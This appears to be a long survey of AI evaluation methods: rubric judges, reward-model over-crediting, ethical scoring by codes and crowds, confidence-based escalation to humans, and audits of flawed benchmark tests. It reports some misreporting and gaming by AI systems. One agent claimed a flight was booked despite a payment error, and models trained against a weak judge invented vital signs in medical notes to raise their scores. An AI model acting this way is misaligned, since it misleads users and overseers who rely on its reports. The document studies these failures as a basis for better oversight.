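*Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of agents that report success after failing. In one case, an agent told a customer that a flight was "successfully booked" although the booking system had returned a payment error, and a generic judge passed the agent.

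Their method starts with a generic rubric and 85 customer-service agent records with known outcomes. A language model receives the cases the judge got wrong, along with their true outcomes, and rewrites the rubric to describe visible signs of success or failure. The method keeps the version that best matches the outcomes of 26 other records.

On 62 new records, including 52 failures, the judge passed nine failed runs with the generic rubric and six with the new one. This is a reduction of one third, although the paper describes it as roughly half. Accuracy rose from 72.6% to 77.4%, which could easily be chance and is still below the 83.9% that failing every run would have scored. With either rubric, the judge recognised only two of the ten successful runs, so six of the eight runs it passed with the new rubric had failed.

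The true outcomes came from a program that inspected the customer-service database, so this result doesn't depend on a stronger model's judgement. But Quinn and colleagues didn't train an agent on the new score, so nobody knows whether the improvement would last if an agent were trained to raise the score.

### Letting a program check what it can

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) limits how much a judge model decides. The method is for questions about images, and its rubrics separate criteria that a program can check from those that need judgment. For example, if an answer must give the time on a clock, a language model only extracts the time from the answer, and a program compares it with the correct one. The language model isn't given the correct time, which it might copy, or the image, because it might work out the time itself and credit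 the answer with it.

Some criteria are marked as essential, and clearly failing any of them sets the whole reward to zero. A model therefore can't make up for a serious error by meeting many minor criteria. On HealthBench, by contrast, an answer with dangerous advice can make up for it this way.

To test the scoring, the researchers built 1,000 faulty answers. When a judge model decided every criterion itself, it gave undeserved credit on 15.1% of checks for answers that never made a final choice and on 21.2% for answers designed to fool it. Having a program check criteria where possible lowered these rates to 11.5% and 18.0%. On ordinary answers, accuracy was 95.3% without the program and 95.0% with it, so a standard agreement test would have missed the benefit. The labels for these tests came from votes by leading models, not from people.

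Models trained this way scored an average of 0.8 to 1.7 points higher across 15 benchmarks than models rewarded only for the final answer. These benchmarks have reference answers, so the gain doesn't depend only on a stronger model's judgment. However, the researchers reported the checkpoint that scored best on these same benchmarks for each method, which may make both methods look better than they are.

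### Labelling the outputs that training will find

Experts who correct a judge usually label ordinary outputs, which seldom include the ones it badly overrates. Envelope sampling, the method from Dandapanthula and colleagues, looks for those outputs before the final training run:

1. Optimise the model against the current judge.
2. Draw outputs from the optimised model, giving extra weight to its less probable ones.
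3. Have experts label these outputs, and revise the judge where its scores are wrong.
4. Train the original model with the revised judge.

The researchers tested this on notes written from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge rewarded complete notes, so notes with invented vital signs, such as a blood pressure nobody had measured, scored well. Only 1.6% of the untrained model's notes had three or more invented vital signs, so eight random notes would include such a case only about 12% of the time. GPT-5.6 Terra labelled eight notes in place of physicians, and another model revised the judge's rubric to correct the mismatches. These are the results after training:

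| Model | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Trained, rubric revised using ordinary notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Trained, rubric revised using envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Envelope sampling prevented the damage but hardly improved on the untrained model's quality. GPT-5.6 Terra also provided the quality ratings, so physicians still need to confirm the result.

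The trivia experiment is firmer evidence because its questions have known answers. The error rate was still above 33% after 256 labels on ordinary answers, but fell to 2.1% with the same number of labels on envelope samples, below the original model's 3.1%. However, the calculation covered only two possible answers per question. The theory also assumes that the judge's scores are fairly close to the truth, which developers usually can't verify.

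### When training on a score works

Training on a learned score can produce real improvements. People preferred summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' model to human-written ones, and an airline agent tuned on AutoMetrics did about as well as one tuned on the true measure of success. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, the medical model trained with the stronger judge was still improving on HealthBench at the last checkpoint.

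It helps to know when to stop training with a weaker judge, but that judge's score is no guide because it keeps rising. Mahmoud and colleagues compare the probability the model assigns to its own rubric-guided answers with and without the rubric in the prompt. The two probabilities move closer together as the model learns what the rubric requires. In all four main runs, they were closest within 100 training steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. This comparison doesn't require an outside judge, but it can't show what the rubric leaves out.

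Developers can also update the evaluator as the model changes. They usually collect new human comparisons of the current model's outputs and retrain the reward model, which is expensive. Fan and Yoon instead revise the rubric between stages of training. For example, they might change "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". They accept a revision only if it keeps the original meaning and brings the judge's scores on separate answers closer to those of a panel of reference models. They also give more weight to the kinds of criteria the model often fails, and require evidence in the answer before giving credit.

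On PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions with expert answers, training with a fixed rubric raised one model's accuracy from 52.6% to 72.4%, and the full method raised it to 78.4%. Both rubrics included the expert's answer, which probably explains why even the fixed one worked so well. Another training algorithm reached 76.6% without the method, and each result comes from a single run, so the full method's extra benefit is uncertain.

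The finished rubric was much less useful for training a new model from the start. A model trained this way scored 9.0 for accuracy on the hard subset of HealthBench, compared with 13.0 for the full method and 10.6 for ordinary training with the original rubric. A rubric revised to correct the mistakes one model made late in training may not suit a model that is just starting.

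## Can a score say whether an answer is ethically sound?

Suppose a manager tells a chatbot that women are too emotional for leadership and asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. Someone scoring the reply could check whether it follows a stated rule, such as warning about the penalties for discrimination, or whether it matches what a given group of people wants, which might be a moral objection or a neutral tone. They could also try to judge whether it is the right way to answer. A score can measure rule-following and agreement with a group, with the kinds of errors described in earlier sections. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether any score can measure rightness.

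### Applying a fixed ethical rule

In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) test whether chatbots behave in ways that encourage unhealthy attachment. They wrote a set of rules, the Social AI Design Code, after consulting more than 30 psychologists, safety staff at AI companies, and lawyers involved in cases where young users came to serious harm. A chatbot breaks the code if, for example, it praises users unprompted, claims to have hobbies, or doesn't disclose that it is an AI to someone who seems to think it is a person. Users can override most of these rules by asking for role play. The benchmark has 969 opening messages, taken or adapted from real chats, and 3,147 checks. For each check, Claude Opus 4.6 decides whether a reply violates one requirement.

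Six people labelled replies using the same rules, with two people for each reply. A second study used 20 replies for each of nine requirements. The table gives agreement, with Cohen's kappa in brackets:

| Replies | Two people | Judge and a person |
|---|---|---|
| First study (90) | 88.9% (0.76) | 86.7% (0.71) |
| Second study (180) | 86.7% (0.73) | 82.2% (0.65) |
| Made-up personal information (20) | 95.0% (0.90) | 97.5% (0.95) |
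| Going along with the user's claims (20) | 80.0% (0.57) | 70.0% (0.42) |
| Flattery (20) | 90.0% (0.76) | 70.0% (0.44) |

Overall, the judge applied the code about as consistently as people did, though less so in the second study. It had the most trouble with flattery, where it must decide whether praise is more than a message deserves. The raters belonged to the researchers' own group, so outsiders might agree less with one another and with the judge.

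The violation rates also depend on which model is the judge. Claude Opus 5.5 violated the code in 28.5% of checks when Claude Opus 4.6 was the judge, but in 41.2% when GPT-5.4 was. Huang and colleagues had revised the wording until Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts matched their own reading, and another model may apply the same wording differently. Both judges ranked the models in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of at least 0.96.

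None of this shows that the code is good. The raters and the judge all had the text of a rule and decided whether a reply broke it. If the code had required a compliment in every reply, they could have agreed just as well on which replies contained one, and the most flattering models would have scored best.

Support for the code has to come from evidence about its effects. Huang and colleagues cite the court cases and psychological research linking flattery and self-disclosure to attachment. They don't claim that a single violation harms anyone, and measuring harm would require following users over time. They also acknowledge that not everyone shares the values the code reflects. A lonely adult might knowingly want a warm chatbot, and the evidence of risk doesn't determine how much weight that wish deserves.

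### What a crowd wants

Users often give good ratings to flattery and claims of special understanding, which this code prohibits. A reward model trained on those ratings could therefore give a high score to a reply that violates the code. Experts may be right about the risk, but most of the people affected by the rules had no say in them.

In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) asked a wider group of about 1,000 people from 19 countries to judge answers to invented prompts on which people's values differ. Each person saw up to 20 prompts. For each prompt, they ranked four answers and then rated six prepared criteria from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this). They could also write and rate their own criteria, which nobody else saw. Language models then filtered out unclear and irrelevant material, leaving 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

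The researchers released two rubrics for each prompt. The full rubric keeps every usable criterion, about 15 on average, including those that conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is to avoid moral or religious commentary unless asked, and another is to include relevant Islamic context. A language model makes the condensed rubric by merging similar criteria and selecting up to four that are highly rated and compatible, with some human review.

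In the full rubric, the weight of a criterion is

weight = average rating × (number of raters)^(1/4)

The fourth root of 16 is 2, so a criterion that 16 people rate +6 on average weighs 12. The same rating from one person weighs 6. As on HealthBench, the score is the answer's total divided by the highest possible total. Here are three criteria based on the rubric for the manager's question, with invented ratings:

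| Criterion | Average rating | Raters | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns about the legal risks | +6 | 16 | +12 |
| States a clear moral objection | +6 | 1 | +6 |
| Encourages job advertisements for men only | −9 | 1 | −9 |

An answer that only warns about the law scores 12/18, or 67%. If it also suggests advertising to men only, it scores (12 − 9)/18, or 17%. The condensed rubric has no weights, so an answer that meets three of its four criteria scores 75%.

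The fourth root of the number of raters grows slowly, so people who write their own criteria have a lot of influence. A criterion that 16 people rate +4 gets a weight of 8, less than the 10 given to a criterion that a single person writes and rates +10. Participants saw only six prepared criteria per prompt, so more than half of the criteria in a typical full rubric probably come from one person each.

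### Predicting a person and predicting a crowd

Hitzig and colleagues tested the scores on new answers to 140 of the prompts. They recruited 982 people, 685 of whom had taken part before. Each person ranked three answers to a prompt: the crowd's earlier favourite, a rewrite that added criteria from the full rubric, and a rewrite that aimed only at general improvement. When two answers had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one just over 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The researchers also compared the scores with the average of everyone's rankings for each prompt. The full rubric put 75% of pairs in the same order as the average ranking, and the condensed one 76%.

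The crowd is easier to predict because averaging removes much of the disagreement between individuals. Suppose that 70% of people prefer one answer in every pair, and that the score favours the majority's choice in three pairs out of four. It then matches the crowd 75% of the time, but it matches individuals only

0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 60%

of the time. Even a score that always sided with the majority would disagree with 30% of the individual choices. The 75% therefore doesn't mean that three-quarters of people would be happy with the higher-scoring answer.

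The result also depends on which answers people compare. On the four original answers to each prompt, the full rubric matched the crowd on 61% of pairs and the condensed one on 58%, although the same people had supplied the criteria. The later test may have been easier because two of its three answers were attempts to improve the third. Hitzig and colleagues caution against comparing the two results directly.

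### What the condensed rubric leaves out

Averaging can remove the issue people care about most. If eight people rate a criterion +8 and eight rate it −8, the average is 0 and the criterion has no weight, while a criterion that all 16 rate +2 has a weight of 4. The condensed rubric removes more, because it keeps only a few criteria with high average ratings and drops those that conflict with them. Hitzig and colleagues say this rubric often reflects the dominant views among their participants.

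In the full rubric for the manager's question, for example, one criterion is to state a moral objection to discrimination, and another is to stay neutral and avoid scolding. The condensed version omits both. Its four criteria are to warn about the legal risks, challenge sexist stereotypes, mention the business advantages of women leaders and not encourage men-only advertising. An answer could meet all four without saying that discrimination is wrong.

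The two versions ordered about 90% of pairs the same way, so the condensed rubric predicted the crowd's rankings almost as accurately as the full one. But this test can't detect the loss of minority views, because averaging the rankings also gives those views less weight.

The person asking the question may also belong to the minority. In another example, a parent wants help explaining the family's beliefs about being gay to a child. One of the condensed criteria requires the answer to affirm that same-sex relationships are as legitimate as heterosexual ones. Some religious parents would reject that criterion, and for them a higher score could mean a less suitable answer. (GPT-5's chat version received credit for it, although its answer left a blank for the family's belief and recommended only kindness and respect. This looks like a false accept.)

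### Who is asked, and how their answers are combined

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues measured how much ratings depend on who gives them. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate replies to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. Men rated the replies 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants 44% more than White participants. These percentages come from an ordinal regression, so they probably describe the odds of a higher rating, not the size of the rating.

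The researchers then trained models on feedback from one group at a time. Models trained on women's ratings produced less toxic text than those trained on men's. Models scored higher on emotional awareness when trained on ratings from liberals rather than conservatives, or from White rather than Black participants. The differences were consistent across seven models but small, between 0.035 and 0.049 on the researchers' scale.

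The method of combining ratings had a larger effect. The table shows how much toxicity fell, on the same scale, when the researchers trained models on differently combined ratings:

| Treatment of disagreement | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 0.229 |
| Take the majority vote | 0.158 |
| Use one rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Keep only replies on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

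Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more than majority voting did, and Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information. But averaging did almost as well, so the experiment is stronger evidence against majority voting than against averaging. Requiring full agreement may have done badly simply because it left so little data, since raters disagreed by at least one point in about 85% of cases.

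The outcome measure limits what the experiment shows about fairness. GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of every model's output by a single standard. If men and women disagree about what is toxic, a lower toxicity score doesn't show that the model represents both groups better. Men and women would each need to rate the finished models to test this.

### Written principles and public opinion

A company can instead write down how its models should behave and score answers against that text, which anyone can then read and criticise. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), which led to the crowd study described above, compared the company's own document, the Model Spec, with the public's preferences. About 1,000 people ranked answers, and GPT-5 Thinking ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time, and most often on honesty, fairness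 and objectivity. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure may overstate how well the text itself matches public opinion. The ranking model's earlier training included data on human preferences, so it may have filled gaps in the text with what people tend to like.

OpenAI turned some of the disagreements into changes to the Model Spec, postponed others and rejected the rest. One reason for caution was that participants had judged answers in isolation. A person can prefer a more permissive answer about erotica without considering children's safety, or a more persuasive political answer without considering the effect of giving it to millions of people. This is a good reason not to treat a survey as a policy, but it leaves the company to decide which preferences count, and public input makes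 such a document more legitimate only to the extent that it can change the result. The researchers also didn't ask participants whether the final proposals reflected their views.

### Principles from people's reasons

Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, derive the principles themselves from public input. Their method, Grounded Constitutional AI, produces a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. It uses people's stated reasons because a preference alone can suggest the wrong principle. In one example, a user wrote a message with two nonsense words, and a rater preferred the longer of two replies. The rater had found the shorter reply dismissive because it asked the user to rephrase the message in English, but a model might infer from the preference alone that people want detail.

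A language model rewrites such reasons as general principles, groups similar ones and summarises each group. The method keeps the principles that best predict people's choices. It then adds others from a survey of how people think AI should behave, because raters comparing ordinary answers rarely have reason to mention safety or discrimination. The test constitution had ten principles, five from each source.

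Of 51 participants, 41 personally preferred this constitution to one inferred from preferences alone, and 40 preferred it for governing AI in the United States. But when 50 other people rated the principles one at a time, they rated the two sets almost the same. The clearest gap, on fairness, favoured the older method. Bell and colleagues conclude that a constitution is more than the sum of its parts. I think the main reason is simply that nearly every principle sounds good on its own, with average approval above 4 out of 5, so the two sets differ mostly in what they leave out. Participants who mentioned safety, ethics or fairness all preferred the new set.

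The new method added both the reasons and the survey, and the survey could account for most of the preference, so we can learn little from the comparison about the value of asking for reasons. Still, on 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful output, a small model trained on the new constitution made harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of its answers, compared with 37% for a model trained on the other.

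Bell and colleagues regard the resulting set of principles only as a candidate that the people affected should discuss and ratify. The automatic scores used to select the principles don't count as votes, because nobody had seen the principles when they gave their reasons.

### Looking for wiser values

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) reject averaging in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* They argue that people often seem to disagree because they have different situations in mind, and that people's values improve as they learn. An average, they say, would keep "the fat middle of wisdom, rather than the forward edge".

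Their alternative is a moral graph. A chatbot first interviews each participant about a difficult prompt, such as a Christian girl's request for advice about an abortion. If the participant responds with a slogan, the chatbot asks what they paid attention to when they made a similar choice. The result is a "values card" that lists what matters to them in that situation.

Participants then compare cards. One value counts as wiser than another if a person who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other, because the wiser value clarifies what was important about the other or balances it with other concerns. For example, participants considered it wiser to help users put their own understanding into words than to give them a list of different viewpoints. Each judgement that a majority supports becomes an arrow in the graph. PageRank, a method developed for ranking web pages, then finds the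 leading values. If people consider B wiser than A and C wiser than B, some of the support for B passes on to C.

In a trial with 500 Americans, the process produced 85 values and 100 arrows. When participants saw where their own value was placed, 89% considered it fair. The trial also gave some evidence that the method finds relevant experience without anyone choosing the experts. As more people took part, the value most often expressed by women who had had or considered an abortion rose towards the top of the PageRank results, but slipped slightly in a direct count of votes.

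That is one value on one topic. A more serious weakness is that participants judged the values through stories written by GPT-4. Each story described a person who moved from one value to another, and GPT-4 had instructions to make the change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Participants then said whether the person had become wiser, so a persuasive story could have led them to say yes. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They also have no solution for conflicts in which one side must lose, and the method may work less well outside the United States.

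### Can a score show that an answer is right?

A participant can consider a process fair and still think its result is wrong. Majorities can also be wrong, as those that accepted slavery were. Even an accurate measure of how many people agree with an answer therefore doesn't show that the answer is right.

*Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) argues that a benchmark for ethics presupposes a ground truth, meaning moral facts that people can know. Experts disagree about whether there are any. If no such facts exist, the paper argues, benchmarking ethics is impossible because there is nothing to compare an answer with.

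The claim that every ethical benchmark needs moral facts seems too strong, since a score can measure whether an answer follows a code or matches a crowd's view without them. Some philosophers also hold that a moral claim can be correct because people would accept it under fair conditions, even if no moral facts exist independently of human judgement. But the argument still raises a practical problem, even if such facts do exist. No instrument detects them, so the answer key has to come from somebody's judgement. The score measures agreement with that judgement, so it can't show that an answer is right unless the judgement is right.

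ETHICS, a well-known dataset of moral judgements, labels pushing an elderly man in a wheelchair to the ground "unacceptable". Almost anyone would say that a model that approves of this is wrong. Such examples can reveal gross failures, but they offer little guidance on the questions that divide people. *Is ETHICS about ethics?* (2024) adds that philosophers developed moral theories to organise moral considerations, not to measure behaviour. A model that knows the theories may still act badly.

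*MoReBench* (2025) scores the reasoning in an answer to try to avoid needing a single correct verdict. For 1,000 moral cases, experts wrote more than 23,000 criteria for what a good answer should consider. These criteria can show that an answer overlooked someone a decision would hurt, even when experts disagree about the decision. By these criteria, models' moral reasoning was still limited. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) then scored answers with revised and model-written rubrics, and concluded that models identify and weigh moral considerations at least as well as experts. The papers disagree partly about which considerations belong in the rubric, which more accurate scoring can't settle.

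A model may also give good moral reasoning that has little to do with what it does. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) tested 13 models and found that nearly all their explanations used the language of the highest stages of moral development, regardless of model size. Some models chose actions that didn't fit their explanations. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) discusses the underlying concern that a model may imitate moral reasoning without having stable commitments, which Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem. One partial test is to change a morally irrelevant detail and see whether the decision changes, though a model whose decision stays the same may still be consistently wrong.

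A score can't show that the standard behind it is right, so a developer should at least report whose standard it is and who disagrees. For the manager's question, the developer could publish the share of people who want a moral objection and the share who want a neutral tone, broken down by group where the sample is large enough. Experts could add evidence about consequences that the participants didn't consider. This shows the disagreement but doesn't resolve it. Whoever sets the chatbot's default still has to choose between objecting and staying neutral, and justify that choice.

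## Which cases should people decide, and how?

Most of the tests described so far assess an evaluator's verdicts as a group. For example, an evaluator can pass the alternative annotator test and still be wrong about one output in ten, and the result doesn't show which outputs it got wrong. People can't check every verdict, so developers need a way to choose which cases a person should decide. They also need a procedure for deciding them, because people make mistakes too and sometimes disagree for good reasons.

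### Escalation by confidence

The simplest approach is to let the evaluator's confident verdicts stand and send the others to people. It takes four steps:

1. The evaluator gives each output a verdict and a confidence. For a judge model, the confidence might be the probability it assigns to its verdict, or the share of repeated runs that give the same one.
2. People label a random sample of outputs without seeing the verdicts.
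3. The developer chooses a target, such as 95% agreement with people, and finds the lowest confidence threshold at which the accepted verdicts meet it.
4. For new outputs, verdicts at or above the threshold stand, and people decide the rest.

Suppose that people label 500 outputs, with these results:

| Judge's confidence | Outputs | Judge agrees with people | Agreement at this confidence or higher |
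|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or more | 200 | 196 | 98.0% |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 100 | 91 | 95.7% |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 100 | 80 | 91.8% |
| Below 0.80 | 100 | 63 | 86.0% |

A threshold of 0.90 narrowly meets the 95% target on this sample. With 13 disagreements in 300 verdicts, the true rate of disagreement could be almost 7%. At 0.95, there are 4 disagreements in 200 verdicts, and the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 5%. But with the higher threshold, people would have to judge about 6,000 of every 10,000 new outputs instead of 4,000, while the number of wrong automatic verdicts would fall from about 260 to 80.

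Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, turn this into a statistical guarantee by starting at the strictest threshold and lowering it only while such a bound still holds. On Chatbot Arena comparisons where GPT-4 alone almost never reached 80% agreement with people, their method kept agreement above 80% while deciding almost 80% of the comparisons automatically.

The method can't catch an error that the judge makes confidently and people also make. Suppose a version of the bill-splitting function rejects zero people but accepts −3. The judge passes it with a confidence of 0.98 because the code contains an obvious check. If the people who labelled the sample passed similar functions for the same reason, the developer counted those verdicts as agreement, so the threshold looks safe and the faulty function never reaches a reviewer.

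A partial remedy is to have people check some of the confident verdicts by another method, such as running the code on unusual inputs. In the example, a random sample of 200 of the 4,000 accepted verdicts would include about four that people would reject on an ordinary reading, and perhaps some shared errors. The developer also needs a new labelled sample after training a model on the judge's scores, because this training makes confident errors more common.

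### Too many flags for people to read

MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, had automatic evaluators that sent people far too many cases. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes 21 judge-model evaluators that each check for one kind of failure, such as mishandling a student in crisis, stating a false fact or breaking off mid-answer. Analysts read the flagged answers and decide whether the product needs to change. A second model re-examined 140,000 flagged failures and confirmed only 6% of them. Once, a vendor's update to a judge model cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day, although the answers were no worse.

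The team made three changes:

- Most evaluators now run the same judge up to five times and flag an answer only if every run fails it. The system records split verdicts separately, at a lower priority.
- Each evaluator uses the judge model that suits its task best.
- Softer rubrics tell the judge, for example, to pass an answer if the violation is debatable.

The team measured the effect on 2,482 invented test cases:

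| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Flags that people confirmed | 24 | 43 |
| Precision (confirmed flags / all flags) | 0.6% | 48.9% |

Precision on new cases may be lower, because the team had tuned the evaluators on these same cases. The two audits also differed in that people checked all 88 later flags by hand, while fixed rules dismissed many of the earlier 4,002, perhaps including some real failures. But even if all 43 later failures had been among those earlier flags, the earlier precision would have been only about 1%, so the improvement is large.

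Of the 43 confirmed flags, 30 were for malformed or cut-off answers. The evaluators' precision on subtler problems, such as poor teaching, is therefore much less certain. Nobody labelled the unflagged cases, so the results don't show how many moderate failures the stricter panels now miss.

MagicSchool's analysts see the failures that the judge marks with the highest confidence, while escalation by confidence sends people the verdicts with the lowest. The right choice depends on the reviewers' task. Analysts looking for product faults need clear examples, but a reviewer who corrects individual scores is most useful where the judge is likely to be wrong. Rohlfs and colleagues warn that their rule is unsuitable for moderating live conversations, where a missed failure could reach a student.

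### Failures that nobody imagined

To check that the changes hadn't hidden serious failures, the team wrote 570 severe cases with the help of language models. Individual evaluators caught between 73% and 100% of their cases before the changes and all of them afterwards.

The smallest set had only 12 cases, and an evaluator that catches all 12 could still miss about a quarter of similar failures. More cases would reduce this uncertainty, but they wouldn't reveal kinds of failure the team hadn't thought of. Each case clearly violated something an evaluator already checked for, and the team discarded borderline cases. Some models both helped write the cases and served as judges, so the set may favour failures those models easily detect.

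MagicSchool had five broader evaluators that checked whether answers followed all their instructions, partly to catch unexpected failures. But even the best versions flagged between 2% and 21% of the test cases, so the team left them out of the improved set and now plans to write a specific evaluator for each important instruction. This makes the flags more useful but leaves the team fewer ways to discover unexpected failures.

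People can look for unexpected failures by reading random unflagged answers, but this is slow when failures are rare. If a new failure affects one answer in 1,000, a sample of 100 has about a 10% chance of containing it, and people would have to read about 3,000 answers for a 95% chance. Complaints from teachers and students are probably a better source, if someone reads them without trying to fit each one into an existing category.

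### Requiring evidence for an error

When two reviewers disagree about a program, they can often run it. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, applied this idea to SWE-Gym, a collection of 2,438 coding tasks for training models. They wanted to find tests that reject correct fixes, and did not accept any suspected error without a runnable example:

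1. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol read every check in the tests for the reported problem, and flag those that might reject a correct fix.
2. For each flagged check, a coding agent writes a different fix that follows the issue, then runs the tests on it. If the tests accept the fix, it is no evidence of an error.
3. If the two models disagree or are unsure, each reviews the other's fix and they debate the case. This stage handled 374 tasks and cleared 171 of them.

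The audit found faulty tests in 1,091 of 2,001 tasks (55%). Both models upheld 963 of these verdicts, and only one upheld the other 128. The researchers added the missing requirement to the task where they could and removed most of the other faulty tasks. The remaining 1,087 tasks form SWE-Gym-Verified. A small model trained on a selection of them scored 2.4 and 2.7 percentage points higher on two benchmarks than one trained on original tasks of similar difficulty.

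Running the tests proves that they reject a particular fix, but not that the fix was a reasonable reading of the issue. For example, one issue asked for a warning about an outdated kind of input without specifying the warning's wording, but the test required the exact sentence from the original fix. Almost anyone would accept a different sentence. Other cases are less clear, and for most of the faulty tasks, each model judged only whether its own alternative was reasonable.

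Two of the researchers therefore checked a sample without AI help and without knowing the verdicts. Both agreed that 33 of 45 flagged checks required something that neither the issue nor the existing code settled. On tasks that the small model sometimes solved, they agreed on only 25 of 37. People evidently still need to judge what the issue asks for, even when an example is required.

The evidence that a patch is wrong even though it passes its tests is a script that gives the same result on the original code and the reference fix but a different one on the patch. Such a script easily shows that behaviour has changed, but a person still has to decide whether the change matters. Of 15 such patches, one human reviewer called 10 incorrect and the other called 12 incorrect.

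The rule also leaves some probable errors unproved. Both models classified 656 passing patches as wrong but had a working script for only 484, so Zhang and colleagues left the other 172 undetermined. When the same two models looked more closely at 79 randomly chosen tasks that the audit had cleared, they found one confirmed error and one disputed one. This is reassuring, but the check can't reveal mistakes that both models make.

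### An audit of official evaluators

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, tested the official evaluators of six benchmarks for AI agents. They needed reliable verdicts to compare with those of Veritas, a system that writes evaluators for tasks that have none. They ran the official evaluators on solutions whose correctness they thought they knew, such as the reference solution, the same solution with one step missing, and an attempt that does nothing.

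| Benchmark | Tasks tested | Confirmed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | 82 | 27 accept a wrong solution or reject a right one |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 146 | 33 accept a nearly correct solution; 23 give full marks for doing nothing |
| DeepSWE (programming) | 106 | 36 give full marks to a reference fix with one part removed |
| MCP-Atlas (use of software tools) | 500 | 72 change their verdict on identical input; 47 reject a correct paraphrase |
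| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 33 | 6 accept a faulty result |
| TB-Science 0.1 (scientific computing) | 39 | 3 accept a faulty result |

The last two rows count only tasks whose reference solution worked in the researchers' setup. For Terminal-Bench, that was half of the 66 tasks they tried.

The audit shows why a person should check surprising verdicts. On the last two benchmarks, the official tests accepted 90 deliberately damaged solutions. In 33 of these, the damage had no real effect. The researchers examined the other 57 by hand and found that 42 still met every requirement of the task. Only 15 of the 90 were real false accepts, and without this check the researchers would have counted the other 75 correct verdicts as evaluator errors.

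Veritas's own evaluators tend to make the opposite mistake, rejecting correct solutions. On Terminal-Bench, they accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. Running a known correct solution through a new evaluator is an easy way to find this fault before anyone relies on its results.

### When experts disagree

No program can determine which of two research plans is better. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models could predict experts' choices between proposals for AI safety research. Ten AI safety researchers scored 135 model-written proposals from 1 to 5. Four people judged each proposal, first alone and then after discussing it in pairs. They also wrote comments and said how confident they were.

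The researchers initially disagreed so much that one person's preference barely predicted another's. The table shows how often a preference matched those of the two researchers in the other pair, where guessing would give about 50%:

| Preferences | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| All | 53% | 49% |
| Strong confidence only | 59% | 68% |

Discussion alone did not make people agree more with researchers outside their pair. It seems to have helped only when they were confident, and that improvement could be chance because there were only 65 confident preferences after discussion.

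For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. This left 92 pairs, on which they estimate that other researchers would agree with the label 77% of the time. For many pairs, no other researcher had scored both proposals, so the estimate compares scores from different people. On the 50 pairs where someone else had scored both, they report 83% agreement. The 77% figure excludes ties, which probably raises it slightly, while differences in how strictly people score probably lower it.

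The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels, give or take about 10 percentage points. The others did no better than chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

The models err partly because they apply a different standard from the experts. The experts had instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, but the models did focus on this. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure comes from the same runs as the 60%, it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question, which is worse than guessing. Clearer instructions or different training might therefore help.

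A reader of the *TASTE* announcement on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models had enough to work with. The experts had 150 minutes to discuss and judge 15 proposals, or about ten minutes per proposal. The benchmark therefore measures quick expert judgement, and a careful review might produce different labels.

The recorded discussions show why the experts disagreed. In about 37% of cases, someone had misread the proposal, didn't know about earlier work, or found the text or the task unclear. Better information can resolve most of these. In another 44%, the experts expected different experimental results or gave different weight to importance, novelty and feasibility. A third expert could break such a tie, but that wouldn't show that the outvoted expert had made a mistake, so it is more honest to record the disagreement and the reasons for it.

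### A procedure for human decisions

At least two people should first judge the case separately, because a second opinion formed after they talk is no longer independent evidence. Each should write down a verdict, a reason and how sure they are. They shouldn't know the evaluator's verdict, or whether a person or a model wrote the output.

Reviewers who see only flagged cases will come to expect a fault, even if the verdict is hidden. For SWE-Gym, the two researchers also judged 30 checks that the audit had not flagged. One considered only three of these too strict and the other only one, which shows that they weren't simply finding fault with every check.

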